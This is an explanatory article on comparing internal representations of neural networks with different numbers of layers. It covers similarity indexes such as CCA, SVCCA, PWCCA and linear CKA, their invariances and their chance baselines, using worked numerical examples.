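# Measuring representation similarity between neural networks with different numbers of layers

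## What is compared, and why layers do not line up

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the previous layer's activations, and this list is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers compare representations to study how training proceeds, what extra width or depth changes, and whether separately trained networks arrive at similar internal states. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), contrasts this with functional comparison, which compares only outputs. Outputs are easy to line up because the third number in a classifier's output is the score for the third class in every network trained on those classes. Activations in the middle of a network have no such fixed meaning, and two networks with similar outputs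 may have dissimilar representations.

An activation matrix records a layer's outputs for a set of examples. It has n rows and p columns, where each row is the layer's representation of one example and each column is the response of one neuron, or feature, to all the examples. Suppose two language models process the same 2,000 texts. One has 32 layers with 4,096 features each, and the other has 80 layers with 8,192 features each. Layer 10 of the smaller model gives a matrix with 2,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and layer 25 of the larger model gives one with 2,000 rows and 8,192 columns. A similarity index is a function that takes two such matrices, X and Y, and returns one number.

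### Three mismatches

Subtracting one matrix from the other does not give a meaningful comparison, because neurons have no shared order. Two networks that start training from different random weights can compute the same feature in different columns, so column 7 of X has no particular relation to column 7 of Y. The widths also differ, so 4,096 columns of Y have no counterpart in X. Because the depths differ too, it is unclear which layers to compare. Layer 10 of the smaller model could correspond to layer 10, 25 or 60 of the larger one.

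An index can handle differences in column order and width because each row represents the same text in both matrices. One can measure the distance between every pair of texts in X, which gives 1,999,000 distances, do the same in Y, and correlate the two lists. This calculation doesn't require the columns of X and Y to match in order or number.

This device came out of a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Paul Churchland had proposed that similarity of meaning is closeness in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two such spaces could be the same only if their dimensions were the same, which nobody could establish. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions do not matter as long as the distances between points are the same. They trained small networks to sort light readings into five colours, using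 four different encodings of the input, and compared the networks by correlating the distances between their hidden activations. Networks with the same encoding and different starting weights correlated above 0.87, and networks trained on three of the four encodings correlated above 0.8 with each other. They also found similar representations in networks with different numbers of hidden units. Neuroscientists had a similar problem, because units in a computer model have no known match among the recording channels of a brain scan, and neither do one species' neurons among another's. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed computing a table of dissimilarities between stimuli for each brain or model and comparing the tables. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, cite that literature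 as an inspiration for their work on centered kernel alignment (CKA), now one of the most widely used indexes.

Differences in depth can't be handled the same way. An index takes one matrix from each network, so someone must first choose which two matrices to compare. One could concatenate all the layers of each model, giving matrices of 131,072 and 655,360 columns, and so turn the depth mismatch into a width mismatch. But the resulting score wouldn't show which layers resemble each other.

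When two networks share an architecture, their layers can be paired by position. Kornblith and colleagues use this to test similarity indexes. For each layer of one network, the layer that an index rates most similar in a second network, trained from different random weights, should be the one in the same position. There is no known correct pairing between a network with 32 layers and one with 80. One guess is to match layers by relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its network. This pairs layer 16 with layer 40, but it pairs layer 1 with layer 2.5, which does not exist. Whether real matches follow relative depth has to be tested empirically.

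The work therefore falls into three steps, and the methods in the rest of the subject differ in how they carry out each one.

1. Score one pair of layers with a similarity index.
2. Repeat this for every pair and enter the scores in a layer-by-layer similarity matrix. For the two language models it has 32 rows and 80 columns, or 2,560 scores.
3. Extract from this rectangle either a correspondence between layers or a single number for the two networks.

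Suppose that in the third step we match each of the 32 layers to the column with its highest score. At least 48 layers of the larger model then have no partner, several of the 32 layers may have the same partner, and a later layer may match an earlier position than the layer before it did. Averaging the 32 best scores into a single number hides these problems.

### What a score should not depend on

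An invariance is a change to the activations that leaves the index unchanged. An index s is invariant to a class of linear maps if s(X, Y) = s(XA, YB) for every A and B in that class. A and B are separate maps, each sized for its own network's layer, so the definition works for layers of unequal width.

A layer with two features and three texts is enough to show the main classes. Let text a have activations (3, 0), text b (0, 4) and text c (0, 0). These points form a right-angled triangle, with a 3 from c, b 4 from c, and a 5 from b.

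| Change to the layer | New activations of a, b and c | Distances a–c, b–c, a–b | What an invariant index treats as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation: swap the two features | (0, 3), (4, 0), (0, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | The order of the neurons |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | (2.12, 2.12), (−2.83, 2.83), (0, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | Which neuron carries what, or whether several share it |
| Uniform scaling by 10 | (30, 0), (0, 40), (0, 0) | 30, 40, 50 | The overall size of the activations |
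| Invertible linear map: multiply the first feature by 100 | (300, 0), (0, 4), (0, 0) | 300, 4, about 300 | The relative size of different directions, and with it which texts lie close together |

Rotations are orthogonal maps, as are reflections and permutations. A measure is also invariant to translation if adding a constant to a column does not change its result. Most methods achieve this by first subtracting each column's mean. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) treats invariance to orthogonal maps, uniform scaling and translation as the three that matter for its comparisons. For measures that require equal widths, it pads the narrower matrix with columns of zeros, which does not change any distance between texts.

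Hardly anyone objects to ignoring permutations of neurons, since their numbering is arbitrary. Ignoring rotations is safe in most networks but not all. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes are deliberately tied to scales such as "bright" to "dark". Rotating those embeddings would destroy the link between axes and scales.

The main disagreement is over whether a similarity index should be invariant to invertible linear maps. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of two layers' features that correlate most, is invariant to all of them. Raghu and colleagues, who brought a variant of CCA to deep learning in 2017, defended this invariance by arguing that the next layer can undo any such map. If a layer's activations change from X to XA, and the next layer's weights change from W to A⁻¹W, the product XW stays the same, and so does the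 function the network computes. On this view, X and XA should count as identical.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that training depends on how much activations vary along each direction, which this argument discards. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching one direction changes what a network learns and how soon. Rotation does not have this effect if the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, because training on rotated activations then yields the same distribution of training paths. They also observe that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions of greatest variance). The amount of variance along each direction therefore carries information that networks share, and an index invariant to every invertible map ignores it.

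The other objection is a theorem that applies to both language models. If an index is invariant to invertible linear maps, any two full-rank layers with at least as many features as there are examples receive the same score against a third layer. The smaller model has 4,096 features, and there are only 2,000 texts. In that many dimensions, an invertible linear map can carry almost any arrangement of 2,000 points onto any other, so the index cannot tell them apart. The argument from the next layer is sound as a claim about what a network could compute, but the case against this invariance seems to me decisive for comparing wide layers on a few thousand examples.

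An index cannot be invariant to both rotation and the rescaling of individual features without also being invariant to every invertible linear map, because any such map can be broken down into a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation.

Preprocessing can also change a measure's invariances, and published descriptions of SVCCA, the variant from Raghu and colleagues, differ on this point. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe it as invariant to all affine maps, meaning invertible linear maps plus translations. Klabunde and colleagues list only orthogonal maps, uniform scaling and translation. The triangle shows why the narrower description is right. SVCCA first drops the directions of least variance, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance. In the original triangle, it keeps both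 directions. Multiplying the first feature by 100 puts more than 99.9 percent of the variance in one direction, so SVCCA discards the other before computing any correlation.

### Choices made before any score is computed

The number of layers in a network depends on where one records activations. Many modern networks consist of blocks with residual connections, where each block computes an update and adds it to its input. One can record the sum after the addition, the activations inside the block, or both. Kornblith and colleagues recorded both in a ResNet-62, a residual convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The matrix of similarities between layers showed a grid pattern. Activations after the addition resembled one another, but those inside the blocks did not show this resemblance. Comparing sums from one network with block interiors from another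 will give low similarity scores that have nothing to do with depth.

The same group's experiment with Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, shows how much the layer count can vary. The encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between self-attention (which mixes information across positions in the text) and a feed-forward network (which processes each position separately). Each sublayer offered four recording points. The encoder therefore has 6 layers by the common convention of counting one sublayer of each kind as a layer, 12 if each sublayer is counted, and 48 if each recording point is counted. For the pair of language models, recording once per block gives a 32 by 80 matrix, and recording after each sublayer gives a 64 by 160 matrix. Including the embeddings that feed the first block adds one row and one column.

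The choice of recording point affects which similarity index looks better, as well as the size of the table. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten of these encoders on English-to-German translation, from different random weights, and measured how often the most similar sublayer in another encoder was the one in the same position. With linear CKA, this happened 95.6 percent of the time when they recorded after a scaling operation near the start of the sublayer, and 73.6 percent when they recorded after the residual addition. A version of CCA scored 87.8 and 95.2 percent at those two points.

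A language model also produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a matrix with one row per text needs a rule for combining them. Using only the last token's vector is natural for models that read from left to right, since only the final position has access to the whole text. But that vector is also used to predict the next token, and may reflect how a text ends more than what it is about. Averaging over tokens avoids this problem but blurs differences between positions. The translation experiment instead gave every token its own row, which produced 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences. This requires both networks to split the text in the same way, and models from different developers often do not.

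Convolutional networks raise a similar problem with space. For each image, a convolutional layer computes one map per channel, and each map has a height and a width. Suppose a layer has 192 channels of 8 by 8 positions and there are 2,000 images. Flattening each image's maps into one row gives a matrix with 2,000 rows and 12,288 columns. A permutation-invariant index is then unaffected by the arrangement of positions as well as the order of channels. Klabunde and colleagues describe an alternative that makes each position a row, giving 128,000 rows and 192 columns, so that permutations affect only the channels. But the two matrices being compared must have the same number of rows, and maps commonly shrink as a convolutional network gets deeper. Most pairs of layers at different depths therefore cannot be compared this way unless the smaller map is enlarged. Averaging each channel over its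 positions gives 2,000 rows and 192 columns whatever the map size, but removes all spatial information.

Finally, similarity scores depend on the choice of inputs. Two photographs that are nearly alike pixel by pixel will have similar representations in almost any network's first layers, so early layers can inherit their pattern of similarities from the inputs. Klabunde and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues demonstrated this problem with two randomly weighted networks, which scored higher on CKA than two networks trained for the same task. Klabunde and colleagues also describe work by Jones and colleagues on features that occur together. Faces have both hair and eyes, so a network that relies on hair and a network that relies on eyes can sort the same photographs in much the same way. When Jones and colleagues generated images that preserved one model's representations but broke up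 such combinations, the similarity to the other model dropped sharply. However, Brown and colleagues found that models that scored as similar on familiar data also tended to do so on data from a different distribution, though the strength of this relation varied heavily between datasets.

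## Canonical correlation between two layers

Canonical correlation analysis measures how closely linear combinations of one layer's features can match linear combinations of another's. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) traces the idea to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936.

Each column of an activation matrix holds n numbers, one per example, so it is a vector in n-dimensional space. The linear combinations of a layer's columns form a subspace, which contains everything that a linear readout of the layer can compute. CCA describes the angles between two such subspaces. The largest canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any combination of X's columns and any combination of Y's. Each subsequent one is the highest correlation between combinations that are uncorrelated with those already chosen, and the process continues until no independent directions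 remain in the narrower layer.

In practice a single calculation yields the whole list. Let X have p₁ columns and Y have p₂, with p₁ no larger than p₂.

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that inner products between columns behave like covariances.
2. Find an orthonormal basis for each layer's subspace. Q_X has n rows and p₁ columns of length 1 at right angles to each other, and it spans the same subspace as X. Q_Y does the same for Y. The formula Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) gives one such basis.
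3. Multiply the bases to get Q_YᵀQ_X, a table with p₂ rows and p₁ columns. Each entry is the correlation between one basis column of Y and one of X.
4. Compute the singular values of this table. They are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, in descending order, and each lies between 0 and 1.

A small case shows what these steps recover. Take 16 texts that cover every combination of four yes-or-no properties: long or short, English or French, question or statement, formal or informal. Let a, b, c and d be the columns of +1 and −1 that record these properties. Each column has mean zero, and no two of them correlate. Layer X has two neurons, with activations a + b and a − b. Layer Y has three, with activations b, 3a + 4c and d. Scaling every column to length 1 gives the bases, and their product is this table:

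| | X: a + b | X: a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Y: b | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Y: 3a + 4c | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Y: d | 0 | 0 |

The strongest correlation between any neuron in X and any neuron in Y is 0.71, but the singular values are 1 and 0.6. Subtracting X's second neuron from its first leaves only language. Y has a neuron for language alone, so the correlation is 1. Adding X's two neurons leaves only length, which Y mixes with the question property in the ratio 3 to 4, so the correlation is 0.6. Y's neuron for formality is left unpaired.

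Researchers usually reduce the list to one of two averages, and Klabunde and colleagues give both as standard choices for neural networks:

- mean correlation = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p₁) / p₁
- mean squared correlation = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_p₁²) / p₁

For the 16 texts, the mean correlation is 0.8 and the mean squared correlation is 0.68. Squaring makes weak correlations count for less, since 0.2 contributes only 0.04. The mean squared correlation can also be computed without singular values, because the sum of the squared correlations equals the sum of the squared entries in the table (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 1.36, and half of that is 0.68). Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared correlation equals the share of variance in Q_X that a linear regression on Y explains.

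Canonical correlation can compare layers of different widths because Q_X and Q_Y both have n rows, so Q_YᵀQ_X is defined for any p₁ and p₂. It produces p₁ pairs of matched directions, and both averages exclude the wider layer's remaining p₂ − p₁ directions. A layer with 10 features therefore scores 1 against a layer with 1,000 whenever its subspace lies inside the larger one, even if the other 990 directions carry information that the narrow layer lacks.

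### SVCCA: dropping the small directions first

Orthonormal bases discard the size of each direction, so a direction that accounts for a millionth of a layer's variance counts as much in the average as the one that accounts for most of it. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by removing the smallest directions first. It applies a singular value decomposition to each centered layer, keeps the largest directions that together explain 99 percent of the variance, runs CCA on them, and reports the mean correlation. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (Sankaran, 2021) describes a version that keeps a fixed number of directions, and notes that removing directions also avoids inverting a very large covariance matrix when there are many neurons.

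The 99 percent rule can apply either to the sum of the singular values, as in the appendix of *SVCCA*, or to variance, which is proportional to their squares. In the triangle of three texts, stretching the first feature a hundredfold gives singular values of about 245 and 2.8. The smaller one accounts for 0.01 percent of the variance but 1.1 percent of the sum, so a rule based on variance drops that direction and the rule in the appendix keeps it. With a thousandfold stretch both rules drop it, so SVCCA is not invariant to all invertible linear maps under either rule. Two programs described as using a 99 percent threshold can therefore keep different numbers of directions and return different scores.

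Raghu and colleagues illustrate the need for the decomposition step with three subspaces. A has 50 dimensions. B has 200, of which 50 align with A and 150 are noise. C also has 200, of which 50 align with A and 150 carry other useful information. CCA returns fifty correlations of 1 whether A is compared with B or with C. The decomposition shrinks B to 50 dimensions and leaves C at 200, but it doesn't change either score because the average runs over the smaller layer. The number of directions kept is therefore worth reporting next to the score.

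Raghu et al. (2017) trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and applied SVCCA to corresponding layers. They then projected a layer's output onto the subspace of its top few SVCCA directions, without retraining. In a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Subspaces built from randomly chosen neurons, or from the neurons with the highest activations, needed far more dimensions to do as well. The directions were also spread across many neurons. Even 100 neurons, chosen for their relevance to the top 20 directions, could not preserve the accuracy that those 20 directions gave. Since SVCCA picks directions by their agreement with a second network, the result suggests that the two networks share most of what either needs for the task.

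Raghu and colleagues also used SVCCA to compare every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input settled into their final representations first, and later layers followed, apart from the very top ones. This led them to "freeze training", in which lower layers stop updating one after another. In results averaged over ten runs, the method saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images in both a convolutional and a residual network. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the page for the accompanying code, calls these experiments preliminary and leaves other architectures and learning rates as open questions.

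They also compared a convolutional network with a residual network of a different depth. The lower layers of the two networks were noticeably similar, but the similarity decreased towards the higher layers.

### Convolutional maps at different depths

For convolutional layers, Raghu and colleagues treat each spatial position as a separate example when they compare the same layer across training runs. When they compare different layers, they flatten each image's feature maps into one row.

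Treating each spatial position as an example fails across depths, even when the two feature maps have the same height and width. CCA assumes that row i of X and row i of Y describe the same thing. When the same layer is compared in two networks, position (3, 5) responds to the same patch of the image in both. Neurons in deeper layers respond to larger patches, so position (3, 5) in layer 4 has no natural correspondence to position (3, 5) in layer 9. Flattening each image's feature map into a single row avoids this problem because row i then represents the same whole image at every depth.

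But flattening makes the layers very wide. The layer with 192 channels of 8 by 8 positions becomes 12,288 columns, and CCA needs the covariance of every pair of columns. Raghu and colleagues speed this up with a Fourier transform of each channel, which doesn't change the canonical correlations. If the data include every shifted copy of every image, and the network treats the image's edges as joined, the transformed covariance matrix splits into 64 blocks of 192 by 192. notebook.community's *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, a copy of a later tutorial from the same group, recommends the simpler options of averaging over positions or enlarging the smaller map. Averaging keeps the layer narrow, which matters more for CCA than the computing time does.

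### PWCCA: weighting the correlations

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cutoff with weights. In convolutional networks and recurrent language models, they had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and found that many canonical correlations kept changing long after the networks' performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had converged best by halfway through training stayed stable, while the 100 that had converged worst quickly lost their correlation with the layer. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise, which lowers an unweighted average of the correlations.

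Projection-weighted CCA gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the layer its direction accounts for. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical direction in X's subspace, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the activations of X's j-th neuron. Then

- αᵢ = |⟨hᵢ, x₁⟩| + |⟨hᵢ, x₂⟩| + … over all neurons of X
- PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …)

Morcos and colleagues report 1 minus this value, as a distance.

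The weights come from only one layer, so the index is asymmetric. With the 16 texts, X's two neurons contain language and length in equal amounts, so both weights are 8 and PWCCA is the plain mean, 0.80. Y's neuron 3a + 4c has much larger activations than its neuron b. If Y supplies the weights, they become 20 for the correlation of 0.6 and 4 for the correlation of 1, and PWCCA falls to 0.67. Anyone reporting PWCCA scores for two networks therefore has to state which network supplied the weights. Kornblith and colleagues added the scores from both directions to remove the asymmetry. They also showed that squaring both the inner products and the correlations in the formula turns PWCCA into the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains.

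To test the weighting, Morcos and colleagues built pairs of artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 examples, in which between 20 and 199 dimensions carried a shared signal and the rest carried separate noise. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean underestimated what the layers had in common, PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA fell between the two. They made the noise weaker than the signal, which suits an index that discounts small directions. They justify this choice by noting that networks usually still perform well after their smallest weights are removed.

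Their best-known experiment compared networks that generalize with networks that memorize. They trained groups of five networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. One group learned the true labels, and another learned randomly shuffled labels, with the same shuffle for all five networks. Both groups reached almost zero training loss, which the networks with shuffled labels could only have done by memorizing the images. In the early layers, every pair of networks was about equally similar. In the later layers, the generalizing networks resembled each other much more than the memorizing networks did. A memorizing network was no closer to another memorizing network than to a generalizing one, even though the memorizing networks had all learned the same labels. At the output, the networks within each group agreed closely on the training images, but only the generalizing networks agreed on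 test images. Even among the generalizing networks, distances in the later layers stayed well above zero. The unweighted mean showed the same broad pattern but did not show the rise in similarity over the last two layers of the generalizing networks.

Morcos and colleagues also varied width, multiplying the number of filters in every layer by factors from 0.25 to 7 and training five networks at each size. To keep the comparison fair, they used a random 128 filters from the final layer of every network. The average distance between networks of the same size fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest to 0.28 for the widest. Before training, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 over the same range, so width alone doesn't explain the drop. They also report a correlation of −0.96 between distance and test accuracy, and suggest that the distance could predict accuracy without a validation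 set. The design doesn't support so strong a claim, because wider networks were both more accurate and more alike, and the correlation may not hold among networks of the same width.

The same method sorted 200 networks into five clusters that matched the learning rates used to train them. The clusters agreed almost perfectly with those that earlier work had found by deleting filters and measuring the loss of accuracy. This supports the index, because deleting filters tests what a network does without using correlations between layers.

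### Layers wider than the data

Kornblith and colleagues criticize CCA using a theorem about wide layers, which has a short proof. Let X and Y be matrices with n rows and p columns. Let s be a similarity index such that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible p by p matrix A and every layer Z. If X and Y both have rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The proof constructs a map that turns one layer into the other.

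1. The n rows of X are linearly independent. Add p − n rows at right angles to them, which gives an invertible p by p matrix X′. Extend Y to an invertible Y′ in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. As a product of invertible matrices, A is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The top n rows of that equation are XA = Y. By the invariance, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Nothing in the argument depends on what the layers contain. X could come from a trained network and Y from a random number generator.

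The theorem assumes equal widths, but for CCA the result can be shown directly for any widths. Centering removes one dimension, so a centered layer has rank at most n − 1. If either layer reaches this rank, it spans all centered columns, including those of the other layer, and all the canonical correlations equal 1. For the language models with 4,096 and 8,192 features and 2,000 texts, all 2,560 scores in the layer-by-layer similarity matrix would be 1, provided the layers reach this rank. PWCCA also gives 1, since it is a weighted average of the correlations. SVCCA avoids the problem only if its first step removes enough directions. Flattened convolutional layers have the same problem, and the one with 12,288 columns would need well over 12,288 images to avoid it.

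Some canonical correlations must equal 1 even when each layer has fewer features than there are examples, if the layers are wide enough. With 1,001 examples, two layers of 600 features each have, after centering, 600-dimensional subspaces in a 1,000-dimensional space. These subspaces must overlap in at least 200 dimensions, so at least 200 of the 600 correlations are exactly 1.

### What two random layers score

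CCA also finds similarity by chance when neither layer is that wide. Suppose X and Y consist of independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Each column of Q_X is then an arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction in the n − 1 dimensions left after centering. Its squared components along n − 1 perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis has an advantage, so each component contributes 1/(n − 1) on average. Y's subspace covers p₂ of these axes. The expected mean squared correlation is therefore

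p₂ / (n − 1)

With 512 features in each layer and 1,025 examples, the formula gives a mean squared correlation of 512/1,024, or 0.5, for two layers that have nothing in common. The mean of the unsquared correlations is about 0.64. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026), which studies the same effect in financial data, gives the full distribution of the squared correlations for large Gaussian samples. Wachter derived this distribution in 1980. Its mean is the wider block's number of columns divided by the number of observations, consistent with the formula above.

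The formula includes the width of the wider layer but not that of the narrower one. On 1,025 examples, a layer with 128 features will score about 0.25 against an unrelated layer with 256 features from another network, and about 0.5 against an unrelated layer with 512. Anyone who looks for a layer's best match in a network whose layers vary in width will therefore tend to pick the widest layer.

notebook.community's *Introduction*, a copy of the tutorial that accompanies the SVCCA code, measures the chance level by simulation. Random layers of 100 and 50 neurons on 2,000 examples gave a mean correlation of 0.21. The tutorial then compares the second hidden layers of two networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random layers of the same size. The layers have 500 neurons, and there are 10,000 images.

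| Summary | Two trained networks | Two random layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 largest correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions kept | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

SVCCA has the lowest chance level because it uses only 20 directions per layer. PWCCA raises the trained pair's score by about as much, but its chance level is the same as the plain mean's, because it keeps all 500 directions and random layers give no reason to weight one above another. A PWCCA score of 0.72 is therefore closer to chance than an SVCCA score of 0.73. Averaging the 20 largest correlations selects those that happen to be high by chance, so random layers reach 0.41. SVCCA's drawback is that someone has to choose the number of directions, here 20. The tutorial describes both variants as heuristics and warns that small directions may matter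 in some networks, such as those whose neurons saturate.

It advises using five to ten times as many examples as neurons and computing a random baseline alongside every score. By the formula, chance alone still produces a mean squared correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 at those ratios, so the baseline matters more than the number of examples. Lowering the chance level to 0.05 for the two language models would take about 164,000 rows. Morcos and colleagues mention another remedy, Bartlett's test from 1941, which estimates how many of the correlations are statistically significant so that one can average only those. They left it for later work because it takes a lot of computation.

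### The case for CCA

With enough examples, CCA compares the subspaces that the two layers' features span. These subspaces determine what a following linear layer can compute, because that layer can undo any invertible linear map. The mean squared correlation is the share of variance that the best linear readout of Y is expected to recover for a randomly chosen direction in X's subspace. For the 16 texts, that share is 68 percent.

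CCA ignores the scale of features, which can be informative. In the Transformer encoders that Kornblith and colleagues trained for translation, self-attention and feed-forward sublayers differed consistently across networks in the scale of their features. CKA, which retains scale, showed this difference as a checkerboard pattern. CCA gave identical scores before and after the operation that rescales the features.

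Ignoring scale can be an advantage, though, when the networks differ in depth. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel, and many networks include it as a separate layer. Raghu and colleagues found that such layers were almost perfectly similar to the layers just before them, with a slight drop that they attribute to the 99 percent cutoff. If one network has these layers and another does not, the extra layers add depth but nothing that a linear readout could use. Plain CCA gives each extra layer the same score as the layer before it against every layer of the other network, so the added depth appears in the table as repeated rows.

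## Gram matrices and centered kernel alignment

The Gram matrix of a layer records how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of examples. For an activation matrix X with n rows, one per example, it is XXᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the activations for examples i and j. It is n by n whatever the layer's width. On 2,000 texts, layers with 4,096 and 8,192 features both give 2,000 by 2,000 matrices, which one can compare entry by entry. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the Gram matrix, because rotation preserves inner products, but stretching them along one direction does, so an index built on Gram matrices keeps the information about scale that CCA discards.

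Four photographs are enough to follow the calculation. They show a dog indoors by day, a dog outdoors at night, a car outdoors by day and a car indoors at night. Three columns record the subject, the time of day and the place:

- a = (½, ½, −½, −½), positive for dogs
- b = (½, −½, ½, −½), positive for daytime
- c = (½, −½, −½, ½), positive for indoors

Each column has mean zero and length 1, and no two columns correlate. Layer X has the features 3a and b, so it responds strongly to the subject and weakly to the time of day. Layer Y has 3a and c, and layer Z has 3c and b. Any two different photographs have exactly one property in common, so each Gram matrix contains four kinds of entry, and each kind fills four of the 16 cells.

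| Pair of photographs | Entry for X | Entry for Y | Entry for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph with itself | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Same subject | 2 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Same time of day | −2 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Same place | −2.5 | −2 | 2 |

### From inner products to CKA

One way to measure how well two Gram matrices agree is to multiply their matching entries and add the products. For X and Y this gives 4 × (6.25 + 4 + 5 + 5) = 81. Comparing features instead of photographs gives the same number in three steps.

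1. Both tables are symmetric, so the sum of the products of matching entries equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix.
2. Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves the trace unchanged, so tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY).
3. The right-hand side is the trace of YᵀX times its own transpose, which is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm, written ‖YᵀX‖²_F.

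The matrix YᵀX has one row for each feature of Y and one column for each feature of X. Each entry is the inner product of two features over all the examples. For the photographs, the only nonzero entry pairs 3a with 3a. It equals 9, and its square is 81. Kornblith and colleagues build their index on this identity, so comparing two layers' similarity structures is the same calculation as comparing all their features in pairs.

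The sum is meaningful only after centering. Suppose X and Z each gain a third neuron that outputs 5 for every photograph. This neuron carries no information about the photographs, but it adds 25 to every entry of both Gram matrices. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, flattened into vectors, then rises from 0.01 to 0.99. Subtracting each neuron's mean over the photographs turns the constant neuron into a column of zeros and removes the effect.

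When inner products measure the similarity between examples, centering the features is enough. Other similarity measures may have no explicit list of features, so one centers the n by n similarity table K directly by computing HKH. The centering matrix H has 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Computing HKH subtracts from each entry of K the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole table. For K = XXᵀ, HKH is the Gram matrix of the centered features.

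The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares two tables K and L after centering:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

With the linear kernels K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) equals the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y. Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent, and proved that its estimate from n samples approaches the true value at a rate of 1/√n. Linear HSIC can be zero even when the variables are dependent. For example, a variable that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has no correlation with its square, although it completely determines the square.

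HSIC also depends on the overall size of the activations. Multiplying X by 10 multiplies the score by 100, so a search for the best match to a layer would favour whichever layers of the other network have large activations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) removes this dependence by dividing by each table's score with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

For centered features and plain inner products, the formula becomes linear CKA:

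CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

*SOTAlign* (2026), which aligns vision and language models, describes CKA as the cosine similarity between the two centered Gram matrices, each written as a vector of n² numbers. The score lies between 0 and 1. Linear CKA is 1 only if one centered Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, which happens when the examples form the same shape in both layers up to rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling. It is 0 when no feature of X correlates with any feature of Y. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA is equivalent to two older statistics, Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951) and the RV coefficient (1976).

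### The same sum with and without weights

Principal components show exactly how CKA differs from CCA. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the principal components of X, each written as a column of values across the examples and scaled to length 1. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the sums of squares these components account for, which are proportional to their variances. Let v and μ denote the same quantities for Y. The centered Gram matrix of X is then λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …, and substituting this into the formula for linear CKA gives a double sum. The mean squared canonical correlation is a sum over the same pairs:

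- mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p₁
- linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

p₁ is the width of the narrower layer, and ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the correlation between component i of X and component j of Y. CCA counts every pair equally, while CKA multiplies each squared correlation by the variances of both components. SVCCA and PWCCA also reduce the influence of low-variance directions, but Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA treats the two layers symmetrically and needs no matrix decomposition.

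The photographs make the difference as large as possible. X has the components a, with weight 9, and b, with weight 1.

| Comparison | Component in common | Canonical correlations | Mean CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = [3a, b] with Y = [3a, c] | a | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 81/82 = 0.988 |
| X = [3a, b] with Z = [3c, b] | b | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1/82 = 0.012 |

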